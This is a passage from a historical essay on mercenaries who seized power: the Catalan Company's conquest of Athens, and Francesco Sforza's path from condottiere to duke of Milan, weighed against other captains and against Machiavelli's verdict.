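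The dynasty lost Sicily through a marriage it had arranged itself. Roger II's grandson, William II, had no children, and in 1186 his aunt Constance married Henry of Hohenstaufen, heir to the western empire. When William died in 1189, many of the nobles preferred Tancred of Lecce, an illegitimate grandson of Roger, to a German king. Tancred held off Henry's first invasion but died early in 1194, leaving a child as his heir. Henry, now emperor, returned with Genoese and Pisan ships and money from the ransom of Richard I of England, and met little resistance. He was crowned in Palermo on Christmas Day 1194, exactly sixty-four years after Roger's coronation.

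## The Catalan Company and the Duchy of Athens

A century after the Norman dynasty lost Sicily, the end of another war over the island left a mercenary army unemployed. The Crown of Aragon and the Angevins, the French dynasty that ruled Naples, had been fighting over Sicily since 1282. In August 1302 they made peace at Caltabellotta. Frederick, the Aragonese prince who kept the island as its king, no longer needed the soldiers who had defended it and could not afford to keep them. Many were almogavars, light infantry from the frontier wars of Spain who fought with swords and darts.

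Roger de Flor, a former Knight Templar who had commanded ships for Frederick, gathered these men into a new company and looked for an employer abroad. Most of the detail about what followed comes from Muntaner's *Chronicle* (2000), the English translation of a memoir begun in 1325 by Ramon Muntaner, who kept the Company's accounts. He witnessed events until 1307, but his account is partisan. He wrote that Roger also feared the Templars would ask the pope to have him handed over, which would force Frederick to obey or go back to war.

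The Byzantine emperor, Andronikos II, was losing western Anatolia to the Turks. Roger's envoys asked him for four ounces of gold a month for each armoured horseman and one for each foot soldier, plus two months' pay for the journey home for anyone who wanted to leave. Roger also wanted to marry the emperor's niece and receive the title of Grand Duke, which carried command of the imperial forces, and Andronikos agreed to all the terms.

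Frederick was glad to see the expedition go, though he did not send it. He gave Roger ten galleys, and every man, woman and child got a hundredweight of biscuit and five cheeses. The Company reached Constantinople in the autumn of 1303. Muntaner counts 1,500 horsemen, 4,000 almogavars and about 1,000 others, most of them with wives or mistresses and children. Ayensa i Prat (2020), in *Catalan domination in Greece during the 14th century*, thinks Muntaner may have slightly inflated these figures. The Byzantine historian Nikephoros Gregoras puts the whole force at only 1,000.

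### Bad coin and a murder

The Company spent its first winter at Artaki, on the Asian side of the Sea of Marmara, where Greek householders had to feed the soldiers on credit. By spring some men owed their hosts more than a year's pay. Roger collected the soldiers' copies of the bills, burned them in the square and said that his treasurer would pay the Greeks. He then gave the soldiers four months' wages in gold. Muntaner calls this the most generous gift a lord had made to his vassals in a thousand years. The Byzantine historian George Pachymeres describes the same army robbing Greeks, raping women and threatening people with an axe until they gave up their valuables. At Artaki the Catalans also fought the Alans, nomad cavalry in Byzantine pay, and killed their chief's son.

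In 1304 Roger marched inland and beat the Turks near Philadelphia. Muntaner writes that the Company then went on to the border of Armenia, where it killed 18,000 Turks in one day. Ayensa i Prat notes that some modern historians doubt that the inland campaign took place.

Andronikos called the Company back to Europe that autumn and lodged it on the Gallipoli peninsula. He now owed more than he could easily pay, so he minted coins worth less than three Barcelona pence and ordered people to accept them at eight. The soldiers passed the coins on to their Greek hosts, who hated the soldiers for it. Muntaner believed Andronikos had issued the coins to cause this hatred.

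To keep Roger more cheaply, the emperor also made him Caesar, one of the highest ranks in the empire, and offered him Anatolia and the Aegean islands to divide among his followers. The emperor would pay them one last instalment and then owe them no more wages. Roger would have become a territorial prince by imperial grant, although the Turks still held much of the territory.

Before leaving for Anatolia, Roger went to Adrianople to say goodbye to Michael IX, the emperor's son and co-ruler, although his wife and mother-in-law warned him that Michael wanted him dead. On 30 April 1305 the Alans killed Roger in the palace, then hunted down the 1,300 men he had brought with him. Muntaner blames Michael outright. Ayensa i Prat is a little more cautious, noting that the Alans had their chief's son to avenge, but that Michael seems to have known about the plan.

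### Gallipoli

Michael's troops attacked the Company's quarters around Gallipoli at the same time, killed over a thousand people and took most of the horses. Berenguer d'Entença, a Catalan nobleman who had succeeded Roger as Grand Duke, sailed off to raid the coast for supplies. Some Genoese captains invited him to dinner on their galley and took him prisoner. Muntaner then counted 1,462 fighting men at Gallipoli. By his figures, about 9,000 people had come from the west in three contingents since 1303, so roughly one in six remained.

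Some of the survivors wanted to move to the island of Lesbos. The council decided to stay and fight, and had two planks removed from the bottom of every ship so that nobody could leave by sea. In June 1305 the Company broke the siege and then marched out to meet Michael near the town of Apros. It attacked his vanguard before the rest of his army had arrived, and a Catalan sailor on a captured horse stabbed Michael in the face. Muntaner claims that the Company killed 26,000 of the enemy in the first battle for the loss of three men, and more than 10,000 in the second for the loss of thirty-six. These figures are absurd, but the Company did win both battles, and no Byzantine army could now protect the countryside of Thrace.

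The Company lived by robbing the country around Gallipoli. "We sowed nothing nor ploughed", Muntaner writes, and every year the soldiers took as much wheat, oats and wine as they wanted. Gallipoli became a market where merchants sold clothes and armour. The Company also dealt in slaves, many of them Greeks captured on its raids.

Muntaner ran the town and kept a register of every man and his equipment, which he used to share out plunder. After one skirmish, each armoured horseman received twenty-eight gold coins, each light horseman fourteen and each foot soldier seven. The Company had a new seal made, which showed St George and described its members as the host of the Franks "ruling the Kingdom of Macedonia", though they ruled very little of Macedonia at the time. "Franks" was the usual eastern name for western Europeans.

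The Company was short of men and filled its ranks with Turks. A Turkish captain crossed from Anatolia with 800 horsemen and 2,000 foot soldiers, who brought their families, and offered the Company a fifth of whatever they captured. Another thousand Turkish horsemen deserted the emperor and joined on the same terms. If Muntaner's numbers are right, the Company, which had arrived only a few years earlier to fight Turks, now had more than twice as many Turks as westerners. He insists that there was never any strife between the two groups.

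This way of living could not last because it destroyed its own source of income. According to Ayensa i Prat, the Company stayed at Gallipoli for only about two years, from 1305 to 1307, although Muntaner says seven. By 1307 the soldiers had emptied the land for ten days' journey in every direction. Muntaner burned the town and took the women and children away by sea while the army marched west.

### Rival captains

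Entença had meanwhile got out of prison, mortgaged and sold much of his land in Catalonia, and come back with 500 men. Bernat de Rocafort, who had led the Company in his absence, refused to serve under him. Most of the almogavars followed Rocafort, and so did the Turks. Frederick of Sicily saw a chance to take control and sent a young relative, Prince Ferran of Majorca, to command in his name.

Rocafort could not openly reject Prince Ferran, whom the soldiers liked. He persuaded them to accept Ferran as their own lord but not as Frederick's deputy, because Frederick had turned them out of Sicily with nothing but a ration of bread. The offer seemed flattering, but Rocafort was one of the few who knew that Ferran could not accept it without breaking his promise to Frederick never to take the command for himself.

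On the march towards Macedonia in 1307, the rival divisions travelled a day apart to avoid trouble. One morning Entença's men set off early and caught up with Rocafort's, who thought they were under attack. Entença rode out without armour to hold his men back, and Rocafort's brother and uncle killed him with their lances. More than 600 others died, by Muntaner's count. Ferran left for home, and Muntaner went with him after handing over the seal, the books and the clerk to the assembled Company.

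Rocafort next swore allegiance to Charles of Valois, a French prince who claimed the throne of Constantinople, but ignored the commander Charles sent. He had a seal cut with a crown on it because he meant to be king of Thessalonica. His men eventually deposed him, and a committee of four took over, advised by a council of twelve.

Within six years the Company had lost every leader of any standing, mostly to violence. Unlike the Hautevilles, who had replaced each dead commander with a brother, it had no ruling family. But it had a seal, registers, a council, and general assemblies that voted on the most important decisions, so it could continue under almost anyone. In this respect it was closer to a chartered company than to Walker's force in Nicaragua, although no government had chartered it.

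The Company still needed somewhere to live. From the summer of 1307 it camped on the Kassandra peninsula, plundered the monasteries of Mount Athos and failed to get over the walls of Thessalonica. In 1309 a capable Byzantine general, Chandrenos, drove it south into Thessaly.

### Walter of Brienne's contract

Crusaders founded the duchy of Athens after sacking Constantinople in 1204. When Walter of Brienne became duke in 1309, French-speaking lords still governed its Greek population, mainly from Thebes. Walter had fought against the Catalans in Italy, spoke their language and wanted an army to use against the Greek ruler of Thessaly.

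In 1310 Walter hired the Company for six months. He agreed to pay four ounces of gold a month for each heavy cavalryman, two for each light cavalryman and one for each foot soldier, the same proportions in which the Company had divided its plunder. He paid the first two months in advance. The Company took some thirty fortresses for him, and his Greek neighbours came to terms.

Walter then refused to pay for the other four months. He picked out 200 horsemen and 300 almogavars, paid what he owed them and gave them land. He told everyone else to hand over the fortresses and leave. Walter was short of money, so greed may not have been his only reason. A banker from Siena had been helping to finance the campaign. The Company offered to hold some of the captured land as his vassals, much as the Normans had offered to become the pope's before Civitate. Walter refused and called up his barons, with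 reinforcements from the other Frankish states of Greece.

The armies met on 15 March 1311. On the eve of the battle, the 500 men whom Walter had kept asked to rejoin their old comrades, and he reportedly answered that they were welcome to die with the rest. The Company's Turks camped apart and waited because they suspected that the two sides had staged the quarrel to destroy them. Walter led a charge from the front rank against infantry who stood behind marshy ground. The charge failed, and he died in it. Once the Turks saw that the fighting was real, they attacked the remainder of his army, which fled.

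| Source | The Company | Walter's army |
|---|---|---|
| *Chronicle of the Morea* | 2,000 cavalry, 4,000 infantry | more than 2,000 cavalry and 4,000 infantry |
| Gregoras | 3,500 cavalry, 4,000 infantry | 6,400 cavalry, 8,000 infantry |
| Muntaner | no figure | 700 knights, 24,000 infantry |

The *Chronicle of the Morea*, a history of the Frankish states in Greece, describes the two armies as about equal in size. Its French version dates from soon after the battle, and its compiler was well informed. Gregoras wrote some forty years later, and Muntaner was governing an island off Tunisia at the time. All these figures are probably too high. The Company seems to have had about 1,500 western fighting men in 1311, and Marino Sanudo, a Venetian commanding a galley nearby, put the Turkish cavalry at 1,800. The combined 3,300 is a little over half the *Chronicle*'s total, though it leaves out any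 Turkish infantry. Walter's army was probably larger, but by less than Gregoras and Muntaner suggest.

Most scholars now place the battle at Halmyros, in southern Thessaly, because of a study by the historian David Jacoby, whom Ayensa i Prat follows. Historians had long placed it farther south, by the river Cephissus in Boeotia, because Gregoras names the river and Muntaner describes a marshy plain near Thebes. The *Chronicle of the Morea* places the battle at Halmyros, as does a letter that Sanudo wrote in 1327, published only in 1940. Walter's movements also fit Halmyros, since he made his will at Lamia, between the two sites, five days before the battle. If the Company had been in Boeotia, it would have been behind him. There was also a second Thebes near Halmyros, which could explain Muntaner's mistake.

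The best-known story about the battle, in which the Catalans flooded the field and the knights sank into the mud, is harder to trust because it comes from Gregoras, who put the battle in the wrong place. His version and Muntaner's both resemble accounts of the battle of Courtrai in 1302, where Flemish infantry also beat French knights on wet ground. Muntaner's includes the same detail of 700 dead knights with golden spurs. There was probably a marsh, but the artificial flood may be an invention to excuse an embarrassing defeat.

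### From army to government

Most of the men who could have defended the duchy had died with Walter. Thebes did not resist, and the remaining Frankish settlers fled to Negroponte (the western name for Euboea). Some leading Greeks of Livadia opened their town to the Company. Walter's widow, Joanna of Châtillon, held the Acropolis of Athens for a time, then gave up and left.

The victors had no great nobleman among them, so they offered the command to a prisoner, Boniface of Verona, who was a powerful lord on Euboea and an old friend of the Company. He declined, perhaps to avoid offending Venice. They then asked Roger Deslaur, a lesser knight from Roussillon who had also served Walter, and he accepted. He received the castle of Salona and married the widow of its last lord.

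Other soldiers also married widows. In a passage that Ayensa i Prat quotes, Muntaner remarks that some of the new husbands were not worthy to bring their wives water to wash their hands. His claim that the Company divided all the towns and castles among its members by rank is only partly true. Some men seized an estate and had their possession confirmed later, Boniface kept his islands of Aegina and Salamis, and, as Jacoby showed, the Company retained certain castles and lands as common property. In 1314 it granted one of these castles to a French baron who had agreed to help it conquer Thessalonica, a plan that came to nothing.

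Peter Lock, a historian of the Frankish states, wrote that the new government showed a skill "which might not be expected from a band of freebooters". But the almogavars were only part of the Company. Most of its members came from towns, many of them in Catalonia and Sicily, and it had travelled with merchants, notaries and a working chancery. The conquerors set up a self-governing commune in each main town, and delegates from the communes formed a central council that replaced the army's general assembly. The conquerors kept the seal of St George, wrote their laws in Catalan and applied the customs of Barcelona. To find out who owed what, they needed the old duchy's land registers, and probably Greek clerks who could explain them.

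The Company numbered perhaps 3,000 people, including women and children, and lived among a much larger Greek population. It moved into the walled towns, where it could watch the streets from the citadels. Its Turkish allies refused to settle and left, so it also lost most of its cavalry.

The Company's laws of 1311–12 tried to keep the land in the hands of people who would fight for it. Members could not sell or leave estates to the clergy, to peasants or even to Greeks whom the Company had granted the legal status of Franks. Catholic women could not marry Greeks, though Catholic men could marry Greek women, since property and status passed through the father. The Greeks who had surrendered Livadia became "Franks" as a reward and kept their homes in the citadel, but the marriage ban still applied to them. Antic Sabater, a notary who died at Thebes in 1336, was the kind of armed landholder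 the laws aimed to produce. His will and inventory show that he owned fifteen peasant holdings in four villages, as well as swords, a crossbow, armour and two horses.

The Company kept most Greeks at a distance, unlike the Normans in Sicily, who had governed through Greeks and Muslims and recruited them as soldiers. This policy protected the privileges of the Company's members but left them to defend the country largely by themselves.

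### A five-year-old duke

*A History of Frankish Greece (1204-1566)* names many who wanted the Company gone: the Angevin prince who claimed to be overlord of Frankish Greece, the Venetians of Negroponte, Walter's widow, two Greek states and the Byzantine emperor. In 1312, less than a year after the conquest, the council sent Deslaur to ask Frederick of Sicily for protection. The same soldiers had refused to serve under Frederick's deputy in 1307, when they had no land to protect.

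Frederick named his son Manfred duke of Athens. Manfred was five years old and stayed in Sicily, so a representative, Berenguer Estanyol, governed for him. The arrangement suited the Company because its overlord was far away and promised it a great deal. Its members swore to obey the duke according to the laws of Aragon and Barcelona, and in return Frederick guaranteed everything they had taken in the duchy. Later kings swore to respect the Company's own statutes.

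Frederick took firmer control from 1316, when he appointed the Company's chancellor. The next year he sent his illegitimate son, Alfonso Fadrique, who arrived with nobles from Catalonia, Aragon and Sicily and took over the Company's common property for the crown. In 1318–19 Fadrique, with reinforcements from Aragon, conquered southern Thessaly, which became the duchy of Neopatras. He also married Boniface of Verona's daughter and tried to win Euboea, partly with Turkish help.

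Venice, which had a colony and shipping routes to protect at Negroponte, fought back and made truces with the Catalans in 1319, 1321 and 1331. The 1331 truce ended the Catalan attempt to take the island. The Company's delegates guaranteed each treaty alongside the royal governor. In 1321 the Venetian official at Negroponte wanted as many as fifty of the Company's leading men to swear to the truce in person, presumably because he doubted that the governor's word would bind them.

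The popes supported the Brienne family and excommunicated the Company's leaders. The excommunications probably did less harm than might be expected, since Catholic Venice kept signing agreements with the Company. Walter's son posed a more direct threat in 1331, when he prepared to invade with French, Angevin and papal support. The Catalans demolished the great castle at Thebes so that he could not use it, and his campaign failed.

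### Navarrese and Florentines

Royal protection brought a second ruling class, the nobles who had come with Fadrique and held fiefs from the king. The older towns kept their communes and their council. Soon after 1350 the barons split into two hostile parties and the towns took sides, so the Catalans now used much of their strength against one another. The council could still act for itself, and in 1355 it asked the king to dismiss his governor.

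In 1377 Frederick's grandson, also King Frederick, died without a legitimate son. He left the duchies to his young daughter, Maria, but Peter IV of Aragon claimed that a woman could not inherit them. Sicily fell into disorder and could not send help. Juan de Urtubia, a captain of the mercenary Navarrese Company, captured Thebes in 1379 and Livadia the next year.

The remaining Catalans turned to Peter. In May 1380, on the Acropolis, they drew up a document setting out their conditions. Among other things, they asked to be allowed to leave land to the Church. Peter refused, on the grounds that there were few Latins in the duchies and that churchmen did not fight. The Company had made the same calculation in 1311, and after nearly seventy years it was still short of soldiers. It had no steady supply of recruits from home, and its own laws discouraged it from making partners of the Greeks. This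 shortage seems to have mattered more than the feuds or the change of dynasty, because a larger garrison could have survived both.

Peter accepted the title of duke but did not come to the duchies' aid. Nerio Acciaioli, a Florentine who already ruled Corinth, took Athens in 1388. Historians usually date the end of Catalan rule to that year or to 1390, though Nerio did not gain the whole duchy of Athens until 1394. After that, only the island of Aegina still had a Catalan lord.

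## Condottieri: Francesco Sforza and those who never became princes

The Catalan Company took the duchy of Athens from an employer who had refused to pay it. Italian states hired soldiers on similar contracts for some two centuries and quarrelled with them constantly, but rarely lost more than money and crops. The main exception was Francesco Sforza, who served as a hired general for Milan, one of the richest states in Italy, then took it over and left it to his children.

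### The condotta

In the fourteenth century a condotta, the contract from which condottieri took their name, usually ran for two to six months, and captains seldom served the same employer twice in a row (Leeson and Piano 2020, *The golden age of mercenaries*). The contract fixed the number of men, their equipment and their pay. In 1363 two captains agreed to bring Florence 1,000 horsemen, 800 of them well armed, on horses worth at least eight florins each. Florence paid the captains 150 florins a month, while ordinary soldiers then earned between six and fifteen. Soldiers could also keep most of what they took, including prisoners for ransom.

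Captains had to recruit and equip their men before a campaign began, so employers paid part of the wages in advance and deducted it later. A captain could pocket the money and turn up with half a company, so officials inspected the troops every week or two, counting the men and checking their weapons. They also recorded what the horses looked like, which made it harder to borrow animals for an inspection. Many contracts had a fixed term followed by an option period, in which the employer could keep the company on the same terms or let it go.

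Captains promised not to work for their employer's enemies and to tell him before accepting another offer. These promises were hard to enforce because the hired company was usually the strongest force the employer had.

### How employers guarded against a coup

Leeson and Piano argue that rulers put up with foreign mercenaries, including Italians from other cities, because they feared their own citizens more. Florence's citizen militia overthrew the city's government in 1250, and Genoa's did the same in 1257. A foreign soldier might desert or rob the countryside, but he knew little about local politics and had no party to put in power.

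Their model gives the ruler one decision, the share *c* of his army to fill with citizens. A share *g* of the citizens supports him, and the rest will try to depose him if they are armed, so he keeps power with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *g*). Mercenaries never try to depose him, but an army made up entirely of them would cost him a fraction *v* of his wealth *w*. He chooses *c* to maximise

[1 − *c*(1 − *g*)] × *w*[1 − *v*(1 − *c*)].

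If an all-mercenary army would cost a ruler 30% of his wealth, he should hire only mercenaries when fewer than about 57% of citizens support him, and use only citizens when more than about 77% do. Florence was full of feuding parties, and 98% of the 2,040 cavalry it sent against Pisa in 1341 were mercenaries. Venice was calmer and relied on its own people for much longer. Two cities are a weak test of the argument, but it does explain why employers kept hiring men they distrusted.

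In the fifteenth century, individual Italian captains with long careers replaced the roving companies, and it became less safe to assume that mercenaries had no wish to rule. To keep these captains in check, employers hired more than one company at a time, so that no captain commanded the whole army. They also sent civilian commissioners, whom the Venetians called *provveditori*, to travel with the troops and report home. Venice lengthened its contracts from months to years and renewed them almost automatically. It also gave captains citizenship, pensions that covered their families, and land in Venetian territory that they could lose by changing sides.

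The Venetians could also be ruthless. Francesco Bussone, known as Carmagnola, had reconquered much of the duchy of Milan for its duke, Filippo Maria Visconti. He moved to Venice in 1425 and beat Visconti's army at Maclodio two years later. He then fought slowly and stayed in touch with Milan, so the Venetians suspected him of treason. In 1432 they invited him to Venice for consultations and arrested him there, away from his army, which was probably the only safe way to do it. They beheaded him that May.

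### A captain's son and a duke's daughter

Francesco Sforza inherited his trade. His father, Muzio Attendolo, came from Cotignola, a small town in the Romagna, and got the nickname "Sforza" from a commander who admired his strength. According to legend, Muzio was a peasant boy who threw his axe into an oak and joined a passing band of soldiers when it stuck there. *A History of Milan under the Sforza* (Ady, 1907) reports archival research that undermines this story. The Attendoli owned land and one of the few stone houses in Cotignola, and fifteen of Muzio's brothers and cousins became soldiers of some reputation. Francesco took over his father's mercenary company when Muzio drowned in 1424.

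A captain needed land to feed his men between contracts. Sforza's first state was the March of Ancona, papal territory on the Adriatic, which he invaded in 1433. The pope made him its ruler the next year but later tried to take it back. By 1447 Sforza had lost most of the March, and he gave up the rest to serve Milan.

In 1441 Sforza married Bianca Maria, the illegitimate daughter and only child of Filippo Maria Visconti, duke of Milan. She brought him the cities of Cremona and Pontremoli and a legally weak claim to Milan. Visconti spent years alternately courting and fighting his son-in-law. When Visconti died on 13 August 1447 without a legitimate son, the king of Naples, the duke of Orléans, the house of Savoy and the emperor all wanted the duchy, but the Milanese preferred to have no duke.

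### In the service of the Ambrosian Republic

The day after the duke's death, the leading citizens elected twenty-four "Captains and Defenders" to govern what they called the Ambrosian Republic, after St Ambrose, the city's patron. They burned the tax registers, then had to bring back some of the taxes before the end of the month. Pavia declared itself independent, and Lodi and Piacenza let in the Venetians, who were already at war with Milan. Ady estimates that the new government had about a quarter of the duke's revenue but no fewer expenses.

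On 30 August the Ambrosian Republic hired Sforza on the terms he had agreed with Filippo Maria. The contract was meant to stop him from building a state of his own. Of the cities he conquered, he could keep only Brescia, or Verona instead if he took both.

The restriction lasted less than three weeks. Pavia, some twenty miles south of Milan, offered to make Sforza its count, partly through the influence of Bianca Maria's mother. Milan protested that this broke the contract, but the republic gave way because Pavia would go to the Venetians if Sforza refused. Sforza agreed terms with the Pavians on 18 September and acquired an arsenal, a river fleet and a tax income that did not depend on his employer.

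Sforza was also an extremely good commander. Late in 1447 he blocked the river at Piacenza with ships from Pavia, broke the walls with cannon, and let his men sack the city. In July 1448 his guns trapped the Venetian fleet on the Po at Casalmaggiore, and Venice lost all seventy ships. On 15 September he beat the Venetian army under Micheletto Attendolo, his father's cousin, at Caravaggio. The battle took about two hours, although the Venetians had surprised him before he could put on his full armour.

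Each victory frightened the government that was paying for it. The republic used most of the standard safeguards against Sforza:

- It gave commands to Francesco and Jacopo Piccinino, brothers from a rival school of soldiers who hated him.
- When Tortona proclaimed Sforza its lord, another captain, Bartolomeo Colleoni, took the town for Milan, and the Milanese celebrated more than they had over Piacenza.
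- It appointed Carlo Gonzaga, from the ruling family of Mantua, to a separate command inside the city, and then three lieutenants to watch Gonzaga.
- It made Sforza besiege Lodi when he wanted to attack Brescia, the one city that his contract let him keep.

After Caravaggio, Sforza finally got permission to march towards Brescia. Meanwhile, the republic was secretly negotiating with Venice and encouraging Brescia to hold out. Its envoy spread a rumour in the camp that soldiers who stayed with Sforza might not be paid. On 18 October, less than five weeks after his greatest victory for Milan, Sforza signed a treaty with Venice. The Venetians would pay him 13,000 ducats a month until he had conquered the duchy, in return for Crema and the land east of the river Adda.

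Ady thinks Sforza's treachery was a natural reply to the republic's, and that he alone could have held the duchy together. This is generous to him, because although the republic betrayed him in the autumn of 1448, he had taken Pavia for himself a year earlier, nineteen days after signing a contract that forbade it. Neither side could have trusted the other without a large risk. If Milan gave him a free hand, he might win the war and then take the city, but holding him back would waste the best general in Italy.

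### The hunger blockade

Sforza set out to starve Milan because he did not think he could storm it. He took Abbiategrasso, where a canal carried the city's water supply from the Ticino, and then the grain districts of Seprio and Brianza to the north. Piacenza, Novara, Tortona, Alessandria and Vigevano had come over to him before the end of 1448, or soon after he changed sides. These towns had never liked taking orders from Milan, and still didn't when it became a republic.

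Inside the city, the government became more violent as food ran short. A group of nobles began to negotiate with Sforza, but Gonzaga intercepted their letters. In February 1449 the republic executed several of them, including Giorgio Lampugnano, one of its founders. Speaking against the government became a capital offence. Gonzaga left in September and offered Crema and Lodi to Sforza. Sforza accepted Lodi and left Crema to Venice, as their treaty required.

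Venice then abandoned Sforza, as he had abandoned Milan. Its commissioner Marcello had been warning the Senate that such a capable man would make a dangerous neighbour, and once Venice had Crema it no longer needed him. On 24 September it made peace with Milan and gave Sforza twenty days to accept a much smaller state. The Milanese were so sure the war was over that they sowed their remaining grain. Sforza bought off Savoy with a few castles, ignored the deadline and kept the roads closed.

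After losing his Venetian funding, Sforza relied on the revenues of Pavia, Cremona and the other towns, and on loans and gifts from Cosimo de' Medici, the banker who dominated Florence. Cosimo wanted a strong ruler in Milan to stop Venice from controlling the Alpine passes that Florentine merchants used. By February 1450 a Venetian army had got around the blockade and joined the Milanese in the field, and Sforza's officers advised him to retreat. He stayed because a captured official had told him how little food was left in Milan, where people were eating dogs and rats.

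On 24 February a crowd stormed the government palace and killed the Venetian ambassador. At a meeting the next day, citizens proposed surrendering to France, Savoy, the pope or the emperor. Gaspare da Vimercate, who had helped lead the revolt and had once defended Crema against Sforza's allies, argued that only Sforza could bring help in time. Sforza had prepared for this by paying his own soldiers to release captured Milanese militiamen, who went home praising him.

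Sforza rode to Milan on 26 February with troops who carried as much bread as they could and handed it out along the road. At the gate some citizens barred his way and demanded that he confirm every clause of the surrender terms. Vimercate talked them out of it, and the crowd carried Sforza into the cathedral still on his horse. A siege had forced the city to open its gates, so its consent was hardly free, but the siege alone did not decide which claimant would enter.

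### A duke without an investiture

The Duchy of Milan was legally a fief of the Holy Roman Empire, and Emperor Frederick III refused to invest Sforza with it. As Black (2011) explains in *Double duchy*, Frederick maintained that the duchy had reverted to the empire when the last Visconti died, and he hoped to take it for his own family, the Habsburgs. He pointedly stayed away from Milan when he came to Italy in 1452, but he had no army there that could take the duchy.

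Sforza based his title on election instead. On 11 March 1450 an assembly with one man from each household made him duke of Milan, and on 22 March representatives of the city gave him the sceptre and sword. His lawyers argued that the first ducal grant, in 1395, had been made to the city as well as to the Visconti, so the people could choose a new duke when the family died out. To strengthen the case, he had a document forged in which Filippo Maria Visconti gave him all his lands.

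The argument covered only Milan and its surrounding district. In 1396 the Visconti had received another ducal title for their other cities, and no single assembly could speak for all of these. Sforza called himself "duke of Milan etc." and left the "etc." undefined. In practice he governed Como, Parma, Lodi and the other cities through separate agreements on taxes, courts and trade, and he accepted most of the towns' requests even though he was short of money.

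Other Italian states mattered more to Sforza's survival than the emperor did, because they were the most able to remove him. Venice, Naples, Savoy and Montferrat formed a league against him in 1451, while Florence supported him and brought in France. The war ended with the Peace of Lodi in 1454, in which Venice accepted him as duke. Once his neighbours had agreed not to remove him, the lack of an imperial investiture embarrassed him but did not endanger his rule.

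Francesco's agreements with the towns caused trouble for his heirs, though. Milan and Pavia had accepted the family's hereditary right, but the agreements with other towns were personal to him. When he died in 1466, peasants around Piacenza refused to pay their taxes because they thought the obligation had died with him. Como immediately sent his son a new list of terms. After that son's murder in 1476, Parma presented twelve demands within six weeks. Towns could also hold the dukes to the old agreements, as Borgo San Donnino did when it complained that its grain and wine taxes had risen from 500 lire to 1,200.

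The Sforza had held Milan for forty-four years without the emperor's consent when Francesco's younger son Ludovico bought an investiture from Emperor Maximilian in 1494. The deal included his niece's marriage to the emperor and a dowry of 400,000 ducats. Maximilian first kept the grant secret, then published a weaker version, and confirmed the full text only in November 1495. The French drove Ludovico out less than four years later.

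### The captains who fell short

Sforza's rise from condottiere to prince looks less typical when compared with the careers of other well-known captains, especially if the comparison separates men who began as soldiers from men who already had a state.

| Captain | Position at the start | Largest holding | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francesco Sforza | captain's son | Milan, 1450–66 | passed to his sons |
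| Facino Cane | professional soldier | several Lombard towns and control of Milan, to 1412 | died without children |
| Braccio da Montone | exiled noble of Perugia | Perugia, 1416–24 | returned to the pope |
| Jacopo Piccinino | captain's son | Assisi briefly, later lands in the kingdom of Naples | killed in 1465 |
| John Hawkwood | English soldier | small towns in the Romagna | gave them up |
| Pandolfo Malatesta | lord of Fano | Brescia, 1404–21 | lost to Milan |
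| Federico da Montefeltro | son of the count of Urbino | Urbino, 1444–82 | passed to his son |

Facino Cane came closest to doing what Sforza later did. When Duke Gian Galeazzo Visconti died in 1402, leaving young sons, his generals seized his cities. Cane took Alessandria and other towns, and by about 1410 he controlled the new duke, Giovanni Maria. He had soldiers, money and the capital, but no children. In May 1412 he died of illness on the same day that conspirators murdered the duke. Filippo Maria, the duke's brother, married Cane's widow and so acquired his army and towns, which saved the dynasty Cane had nearly replaced. Six years later Filippo Maria had her beheaded.

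Braccio da Montone had served alongside Muzio Attendolo in their youth and later became his greatest rival. In 1416 he conquered his native Perugia, where he had local knowledge and a following, and he built a state in central Italy. But the land belonged to the papacy, which wanted it back, and the state depended heavily on his winning battles. In 1424 he died after losing a battle outside L'Aquila, five months after Muzio drowned during the same campaign. Perugia went back to the pope that summer. Braccio left no adult heir who could hold the cities, but his army stayed together under other captains for decades.

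Jacopo Piccinino, who inherited the leadership of that army, came too late to win a state. He seized Assisi in 1458, while the papacy was vacant, but had to return it a few months later. Ady describes the Peace of Lodi as the end of the age of conquest, because the five main Italian states now used alliances to stop any one of them from growing at the others' expense. A captain looking for a state of his own threatened all of them. Piccinino married one of Sforza's illegitimate daughters, went to Naples in 1465 at the invitation of King Ferrante, and died in Ferrante's prison. Many contemporaries believed that Sforza, who had good reason to stop another captain from taking a state as he had, knew beforehand what would happen.

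John Hawkwood's White Company could put 10,000 men in the field, Leeson and Piano note, and in 1377 he married an illegitimate daughter of Bernabò Visconti, the lord of Milan. The marriage resembled Sforza's, except that Bernabò had legitimate sons. Hawkwood held some towns, including Cotignola, where in 1376 he built fortifications on land belonging to Francesco Sforza's grandfather, but he later gave up his towns in the Romagna. Florence put him on a permanent retainer in 1378, and he spent much of his money on property in London and southern England. There is little sign that he wanted an Italian principality, so it would be misleading to say he tried and failed to win one.

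Pandolfo Malatesta belongs in another group because his family already ruled Rimini and neighbouring towns, and he was lord of Fano before he took Brescia from the disintegrating Visconti state in 1404. He held Brescia for seventeen years, longer than Sforza held Milan, but he lacked an ally strong enough to protect him once the duchy recovered. Carmagnola, then still working for Filippo Maria, took Bergamo from him in 1419 and Brescia in 1421. Pandolfo went back to Fano, a refuge that a man like Piccinino didn't have.

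Federico da Montefeltro is often mentioned alongside Sforza, but unlike Sforza he did not gain his state by soldiering. He was the illegitimate son of the count of Urbino and became its lord in 1444, after conspirators murdered his half-brother. His contracts with Naples, Milan, Florence and the papacy then brought money into a poor mountain state, enriched him and helped him become a duke in 1474.

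If all seven men count as condottieri, two of them passed their largest holding on to a son. Among the five who began without a state, only Sforza did. A success rate of one in five is much too high for condottieri in general, because these are the famous names, and hundreds of captains never held a city. *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure* (Caferro, 2018) summarises the standard account, in which condottieri took over the states they served "in several well-known cases", but it is hard to find more than one case involving a large state.

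### Was Machiavelli right about mercenaries?

Machiavelli, a former Florentine official, made the most famous judgement on these soldiers in *The Prince*, written in 1513–14. In chapter 12 he argues that mercenaries are useless and dangerous, because a bad captain loses the war and a good one uses his victories to make himself great at his employer's expense. Milan's hiring of Sforza is one of his main examples. In chapter 7 he praises Sforza as a private citizen who became duke through his own ability and kept with little effort what he had worked hard to gain. The two chapters are consistent, since Machiavelli is advising employers in chapter 12 and would-be princes in chapter 7.

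In 1448 Francesco Sforza beat the Venetians at Caravaggio and then joined them against Milan. He had difficulty keeping the duchy. In the four years after 1450, he faced a league of four states and relied on Florentine money. He also made concessions to town after town.

Machiavelli's claim about capable captains holds up poorly as a general rule. Hawkwood was capable, and Florence kept him for years. Machiavelli anticipates this objection by saying that Hawkwood never won a decisive victory, so nobody could know whether he would have stayed loyal after one. That makes the rule almost impossible to disprove, because any captain's loyalty can be explained by a lack of opportunity to betray his employer.

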